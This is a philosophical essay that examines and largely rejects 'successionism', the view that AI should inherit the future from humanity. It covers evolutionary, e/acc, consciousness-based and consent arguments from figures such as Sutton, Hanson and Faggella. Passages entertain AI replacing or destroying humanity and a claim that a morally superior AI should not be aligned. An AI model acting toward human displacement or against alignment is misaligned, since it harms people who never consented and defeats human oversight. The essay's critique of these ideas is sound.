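A superintelligence could probably spare the Earth while giving up little, but a few people think that humanity's disappearance need not be bad. On 5 October 2026 Elon Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer, loads the main system and is then no longer needed. In *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, the philosopher Émile Torres (2026) notes that many readers took Musk to mean that AI should replace us, though he did not quite say so.

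Sam Altman had used the same metaphor in 2017. According to The Nation's *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, he wrote that people could either be the bootloader for digital intelligence and "fade into an evolutionary tree branch", or find a way to merge with it. Although he and Musk pictured much the same future, Altman treated the bootloader's fate as something to avoid and Musk treated it as success, so describing that future isn't enough to establish whether it would be good.

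Successionism is the view that AI should inherit the future from humanity, even if humans disappear. The critical blog post *A case against successionism for galaxy brain Gavin* defines it by its usual justification, that destroying human civilisation would be acceptable because "it's just the next step in evolution". The essayist Ginevra Lily Davis, whom Teslo quotes, wrote that "man evolved to mine the silicon". Her claim treats the endpoint of evolution as its purpose, but natural selection has no purpose.

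### From "is" to "ought"

The argument has a premise and a conclusion:

1. Evolution leads from organic minds to non-organic ones.
2. Therefore we ought to help this change along, or at least not resist it.

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1740), David Hume complained that writers on morality move from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be, without explaining how the second follows from the first. To get from 1 to 2, we would have to add that people ought to promote whatever evolution leads to. Few people would accept that if it were stated explicitly. Evolution also led to the malaria parasite, and a doctor who kills it does nothing wrong.

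The added premise also makes the advice puzzling. If machines will succeed us whatever we do, our help is unnecessary. If the outcome depends on our choices, we need a reason to choose succession, and we can't give its inevitability as that reason.

Forecasts can still affect what we ought to do by showing which options we have. *Why I am not a successionist*, another blog post, accepts that trying to build a worthy AI successor would be worthwhile if human extinction were nearly inevitable, but rejects choosing such a successor over our own descendants. The evidence for an unstoppable intelligence explosion is much too weak to show that building a successor is our only option.

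The biologist T. H. Huxley, Darwin's leading public defender, discussed the same problem in a lecture at Oxford on 18 May 1893, which he reprinted in *Evolution and ethics and other essays*. He rejected the view, held by some of his contemporaries, that society should imitate the struggle for existence because it had produced such fine results in nature. He argued that the "cosmic process", his name for the course of nature, has no relation to moral ends. Evolution may explain how our good and evil tendencies arose, he said, but it gives us no better reason than we had before to prefer the good ones, since thieves follow nature as much as philanthropists do. He also warned against confusing the fittest with the best, since if the northern hemisphere grew colder, its fittest plants might be lichens and microscopic algae.

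Huxley then went further than Hume, saying that the ethical progress of society depends on "combating" the cosmic process, not on imitating it or running away from it. Nine days later The Spectator objected that evolution had produced moral obligation just as it had produced the falcon's beak. The philosopher John Dewey, in an essay also called *Evolution and Ethics*, doubted that Huxley believed ethics and the cosmic process were so opposed. The gardener in Huxley's own example, who keeps out weeds, is part of nature too.

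These critics were right about where morality came from, but this doesn't help successionists. If evolution produced both the ambition to build superintelligence and the wish to see one's grandchildren grow up, we can't choose between them by appealing to evolution. Huxley's stronger claim also has a weakness, because if being natural doesn't make something good, it doesn't make it bad either. People who want to resist machine successors therefore need their own reasons.

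### What successionists argue

Moravec called future machines our "mind children" because they would inherit our culture instead of our genes. He hoped we would be proud when they called themselves our descendants. In the same book he described people replacing themselves with digital emulations of their own minds. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) asks whether humanity would be extinct if only such emulations remained, and leaves the question open. Moravec's comparison is appealing because parents usually want their children to outlive them and do better, but it doesn't justify machines displacing people who are still alive.

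In a 2023 essay quoted in Ćirković's *The penalty of Adams* (2026), Robin Hanson argued that AI systems will literally be our descendants. Since natural selection favours instincts to help descendants, even very different ones, he called fighting them "a huge evolutionary mistake". But an evolutionary mistake isn't necessarily morally wrong. If it were, using contraception would be wrong. Fighting AI may not even be an evolutionary mistake. A reed warbler that feeds a cuckoo chick is helping a bird that looks unlike its own young and carries none of its genes, and selection favours warblers that throw the cuckoo's egg out. AI wouldn't carry our genes either, so whether it counts as our descendant depends on whether passing on culture is enough.

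Richard Sutton, who received computer science's Turing Award in 2025, told Patel that year that "succession to digital intelligence or augmented humans is inevitable". He gave four reasons:

1. Humanity has no single government and no consensus about how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually discover how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

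This is only a forecast, and it allows for enhanced humans as well as AI. Sutton then invited people to take "the point of view of the universe". From there, he said, designed beings are the latest of four great stages, after stars, planets and life, and we should be proud to bring them about. But as far as anyone knows, the universe has no point of view, and if we set aside everything that people care about, we would have no reason to be proud of stars or machines. Sutton himself said that we can choose whether to celebrate AI systems as our offspring or be horrified by them, so his four reasons don't settle which we should do.

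Patel accepted all four but wasn't reassured. He pointed out that the Nazis were human, and that nobody would happily hand power to a future generation of Nazis just because they were relatives. Sutton is also open to change because he considers the current situation "pretty bad". Patel replied that a Russian who was tired of the tsar would still have wanted to know what kind of change was coming.

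Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* quotes a Wall Street Journal essay in which Sutton asked whether parents would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. The example is persuasive because turning off a child would harm the child, but turning off a program harms it only if it has interests, and whether it does is the point in dispute.

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, tries to base similar conclusions on physics. Its founder, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, posts online as Beff Jezos. Its founding text, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022), begins with the physicist Jeremy England's theory that matter with a steady supply of energy can rearrange itself in ways that absorb and use up more of that energy. This process, called dissipative adaptation, might help to explain how life began. The text extends the idea to civilisations. *The predictive power of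 dissipative adaptation* quotes its recommendation to follow the "will of the universe" towards civilisations that are better at finding free energy (energy that can do work) and converting it to "utility".

Using up free energy isn't good in itself. If it were, a two-kilowatt fan heater would do twenty times as much good as a person, who gives off about 100 watts of heat. Adding the word "utility" to the claim avoids this result, but then utility makes the outcome good, and we can't learn from physics what counts as utility or whose utility matters. Thermodynamics also gives us no reason to speed up a change. At room temperature, diamond is less stable than graphite but lasts for ages, and we have no duty to convert it sooner.

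### Arguments that don't need evolution

The best successionist argument, which doesn't mention evolution, comes from Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher who organised a symposium in New York in September 2025 about a "worthy successor" to humanity. According to Samuel (2026), in the Vox article *The people who want AI to replace humanity*, Faggella told the audience that consciousness is like a flame and may be the most precious thing in the universe, and that humanity is a torch that carries it. If AI could carry the flame much further, and feel kinds of bliss that we can't imagine, he asked, shouldn't we let it?

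Whether it would be right for AI to succeed humanity depends on two claims. One is that a good life is equally valuable whoever lives it, and the other is that AI minds could live more or better lives than people. Digital minds might live for thousands of years, survive where people can't, and never have to feel pain. Both claims could be true even if evolution had no direction.

But adding up lives like this can lead to strange conclusions. If ten billion people each have a wellbeing of 100, the total is one trillion. Two trillion AI minds with lives barely worth living, each with a wellbeing of 1, would have twice that total. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this kind of result the Repugnant Conclusion. *Eigenism* (2026) applies it to AI and responds with the Shapley value, a formula for dividing credit among members of a group according to what each one adds. If any one of a thousand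 identical AI copies could do a job worth 100, each copy gets credit for only 0.1, and all of them together are worth no more than a single copy would be on its own. By this measure, replacing a varied society with a vast number of copies would be a loss.

This answer works for labour but less well for experience. A thousand identical copies in agony seem much worse than one. *Eigenism* also makes moral weight depend on connections with others, which could mean that a hermit's pain matters less than a popular person's. The Repugnant Conclusion is a problem only for successionists who would accept huge numbers of poor lives, not for those who expect every AI life to be better than ours.

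A simpler weakness of the torch comparison is that a torch can light another and keep burning. Leaving people the Earth's tiny share of the Sun's light would hardly reduce the number of happy AI minds. Someone who cared only about that total might still want AI to have that share, but anyone who gave even slight weight to honoring obligations to living people would not. Faggella's argument is therefore a reason to create AI minds, if they could be happy, but a very weak reason to replace people with them.

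Some speakers in *Why They Disagree* (2025), a catalogue of disagreements about AI risk, also argue that machines could carry life from Earth, or at least a record of human knowledge and DNA, to places that people can't reach. That would be valuable as insurance in case humanity dies out, but it isn't a reason to want humanity to die out.

### If the successors felt nothing

If AI successors had no experiences, their lives would have no value of the kind Faggella describes. Even if they built cities around every star, nobody would be there to enjoy them. The cosmologist Martin Rees regards humanity as a stepping stone to a new form of intelligence, but in Faggella's interview with him, *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*, the case for stepping aside depends on the successors being conscious.

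A successionist could reply that even a small chance of AI being conscious is enough to justify succession. Suppose a future of conscious AI would be 1,000 times as good as a human one, and a future of unconscious AI would be worth nothing. With only a 1% chance of consciousness, the expected value of succession would still be ten times that of the human future. On these figures, we should hand over the world even though it would almost certainly end up with no conscious beings in it.

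This makes sense only if we have to decide now. If the future will last a billion years, waiting a century to learn more about consciousness uses up about one ten-millionth of it. If that century of research raised the chance of choosing conscious successors from 50% to 51%, the expected value of the future would rise by 2%, which is 200,000 times the loss from waiting. Nick Bostrom made a similar argument in 2003, concluding that reducing the risk of existential catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. So people who care most about a vast future have an especially strong reason to wait.

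Verdon thinks there is little reason to worry about "zombie" intelligences, which would think without feeling. *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* quotes his claim that they would be at a thermodynamic or evolutionary disadvantage. He may be right, but nobody has shown that consciousness makes a machine more competitive. Bostrom, in his scenario of a productive economy in which nobody is conscious, assumes that consciousness could use resources without being useful.

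An AI might also be able to destroy us without being able to carry on afterwards. *A case against successionism for galaxy brain Gavin* points out that destroying humanity doesn't take great ability, since we have been capable of it ourselves for decades. An AI could do it and then break down because it couldn't maintain its own power supply, leaving no successor at all.

### What "higher" means

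Successionists often describe AI as a higher form of life, but they have no agreed scale for ranking forms of life. Complexity is one candidate. Kolmogorov complexity, a common mathematical measure, is the length of the shortest program that can produce something. By this measure, a page of random letters is more complex than a page of Shakespeare, because English has patterns that allow a shorter program to produce the text.

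*Alignment and succession*, a blog post, criticises attempts to maximise quantities like this. One commenter agrees that a theory that ranks a cloud of gas highest must be mistaken, but adds that some versions of successionism don't maximise anything, such as a plan to replace every human with a copy of Claude 3 Opus, an AI model from 2024. This plan avoids that problem, but its supporters would still have to explain why the copies were better than the people.

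Intelligence is a more popular measure. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) argues that evolution doesn't show that general intelligence is obviously valuable for survival. It distinguishes survival value from any other value intelligence may have, such as letting us understand the world or reason about morality. The distinction matters because an AI could be better at surviving without being better at anything we value for its own sake.

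David Shapiro once believed that AI should replace us. In *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor* (Shapiro, 2026), he accepts that machines will inevitably surpass people in almost every ability, but he doesn't think it follows that a "superior" machine "must take over the cosmos". He asks by whose standard humanity is inferior, and notes that people already try to protect many less capable forms of life.

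According to Samuel, some successionists believe that AI could become morally better than us, and that it would therefore be wrong even to align it with human values. But if an AI were morally better, we might expect it to treat us well, by keeping its promises and refusing to harm people who had done nothing to deserve it. This would not follow if its morality consisted only of maximising total happiness, but many people would doubt that such an AI was morally better than us.

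### Consent

Most of the eight billion people alive have never heard of successionism, let alone agreed to it. Teslo raises the same problem of consent about "handover", in which people would survive but let a benevolent AI direct their future. The blogger Scott Alexander has defended a version in which "we" first determine to our own satisfaction that the AI is fully aligned, but the people who run the tests might be satisfied long before everyone else. Teslo doubts that anyone could establish full alignment, and asks when most of humanity would get a chance to agree.

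Sutton replied to a similar worry by pointing out that most people already have little influence over nuclear weapons or governments, but that doesn't justify taking away the influence they have left. He also told Patel that change should be voluntary "rather than imposed on people", which he called a very important point. If he applied that principle strictly, he would have to reject any succession that some people refused.

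Lack of consent is a stronger objection to human extinction than to most technologies, because a society can't change its mind after it is extinct. People can't consent to everything that affects them. Nobody voted for the Industrial Revolution, and future generations can't vote today.

Requiring consent rules out many ways for AI to succeed humanity, but not succession itself. The objection from consent would largely disappear if people gradually and freely chose to become digital or to have no children. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) notes that some successionists explicitly oppose tormenting or destroying people, although they remain open to digital species replacing humanity.

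### Loyalty or prejudice

According to Samuel, Google co-founder Larry Page accused Musk of "speciesism" in 2015 because Musk didn't want digital minds to take over. Philosophers use this word to mean giving less weight to a being's interests just because of its species. Peter Singer, who popularized the term, compared speciesism to racism.

*Why I am not a successionist* defends a partial preference for a future in which our actual descendants spread to other planets, even if this took longer and produced less total happiness than an AI future. It compares chimpanzees whose descendants slowly become human with chimpanzees who raise llamas that become clever and kind, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over the planet. It argues that the first group has not lost in the same way as the second.

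Bernard Williams defended a similar loyalty in his essay "The Human Prejudice". He imagined wise and fair-minded aliens who concluded that the world would be better without us. He thought the right question to ask any humans who agreed with the aliens would be which side they were on.

Loyalty has limits, however. Parents may spend more on their own child's education than on a stranger's, but they may not poison the stranger to get their child a place at university. A racist can also claim to be loyal to his own kind, so whether loyalty is acceptable depends on what people use it to justify.

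At present, no one who exists would lose anything if we declined to build AI successors, except perhaps the people who would profit from building them. AI minds that are never created can't miss the lives they would have had, though some philosophers think we still have a reason to create happy beings. If conscious AI systems existed, they would have interests. People could reasonably defend their homes and lives against them, but it would be prejudice to treat an AI's suffering as unimportant because it ran on a chip. Favoring humans is therefore a much better reason not to create successors than it is to mistreat them once they exist.

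### Who wants humanity replaced?

In *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (October 2026), Torres argues that the label "AI successionism" is misleading because it makes the wish to replace humanity look rarer than it is. In Torres's account, successionists want independent AI systems to take our place. Many others in Silicon Valley would hate that, but want humanity to be replaced by posthumans who are transformed versions of people, such as people who have uploaded their minds or merged with machines. Torres calls both groups pro-extinctionist and places them in a wider movement called TESCREAL, an acronym for a group of ideologies that includes transhumanism and longtermism.

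Torres cites Altman's talk of merging with machines and an essay in which Dario Amodei wrote that digital human minds "might someday help humanity transcend its physical limitations". Neither man calls for human extinction in these passages. In May 2026 Altman wrote that OpenAI wanted to build tools to elevate people, "not entities to replace them". Torres accepts that Amodei would probably never say publicly that our species should die out, but argues that it would die out anyway, because posthumans would run the world and ordinary people would use up resources while being useless to them. Torres therefore rejects as completely implausible the "coexistence view" that posthumans and humans would live side by side.

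This argument goes from a prediction to a claim about what people want. People can want cars without wanting road deaths. But people who press on despite a known danger are responsible for it, so Torres's prediction would matter if it were right, even where the claim about motives is wrong. Uselessness need not lead to extinction, though, as the example of retired people suggests. Torres has a stronger argument about the label. Someone who uploads their mind has at least agreed to the change, but their neighbours may not have agreed to live under uploaded minds, so the objection from consent applies to more than AI successionism.

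Ćirković defends transhumanism against an earlier version of this charge. *The penalty of Adams* reviews books by the critic Adam Kirsch and the science journalist Adam Becker. Kirsch argues that transhumanists and the environmental thinkers who would welcome human extinction both want a world without us. Ćirković replies that new forms of life don't have to eliminate older ones. Birds diversified and prospered alongside mammals, and he thinks people who call mammals "superior" confuse the food chain with a "chain of being". He says most living transhumanists consider human extinction neither necessary nor desirable, and that even a world without human bodies could keep human values.

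Ćirković is right that wanting posthumans doesn't logically entail wanting extinction. But the survival of birds isn't evidence of what transhumanists want. He gives no survey to support his claim about most of them, and Torres gives none either. Ćirković's own examples show that the course of evolution doesn't settle who should survive, yet he also approves of Hanson's argument about descendants, which relies on what natural selection favours.

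He makes a better argument against Kirsch's preferred middle way, which would keep humanity as it is. He says biological and cultural evolution will continue whatever we do, so we might as well try to steer them. That is a fair reason to expect humanity to change eventually, but we could steer towards a future that still includes people like us.

Nobody has measured how common these views are among the people building AI, and the available reports are anecdotes. Teslo had lived in San Francisco for only three weeks when she described the resigned employee. He told her that rule by an AI, benevolent if we were lucky, was "not my preferred outcome", but much better than his greatest fear, that everyone might die. He expected people to lose control but didn't think they should, so he was not a successionist. Teslo also overheard people say it would be acceptable for all humans to disappear if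 something better replaced them. She doesn't think this view is common, and says most people there want humanity to survive.

According to *Jasmine Sun on what the people building AI really believe*, Sun, a writer who has also spent time with AI developers, found a smaller group with "successionist-lite" views, who are indifferent to AI running things or even prefer it. Samuel saw people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI at Faggella's symposium and concluded that successionism is "not a fringe view". But attendance at an invitation-only meeting about replacing humanity is poor evidence of how many people want it, and some of those present may have been curious or, like the former congressman Brad Carson, opposed.

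In *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), Jan Kulveit, who also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, suggests why such views might spread. He argues that it is painful to work on or even think about a technology that might kill everyone, and that people can relieve the pain by coming to see replacement as desirable, heroic or inevitable. His explanation fits the employee's resignation, though one conversation can't confirm it. It also has no bearing on whether successionism is true, since a belief held for comfort can still be correct. Other people may find it just as comforting to believe that superintelligence is impossible.
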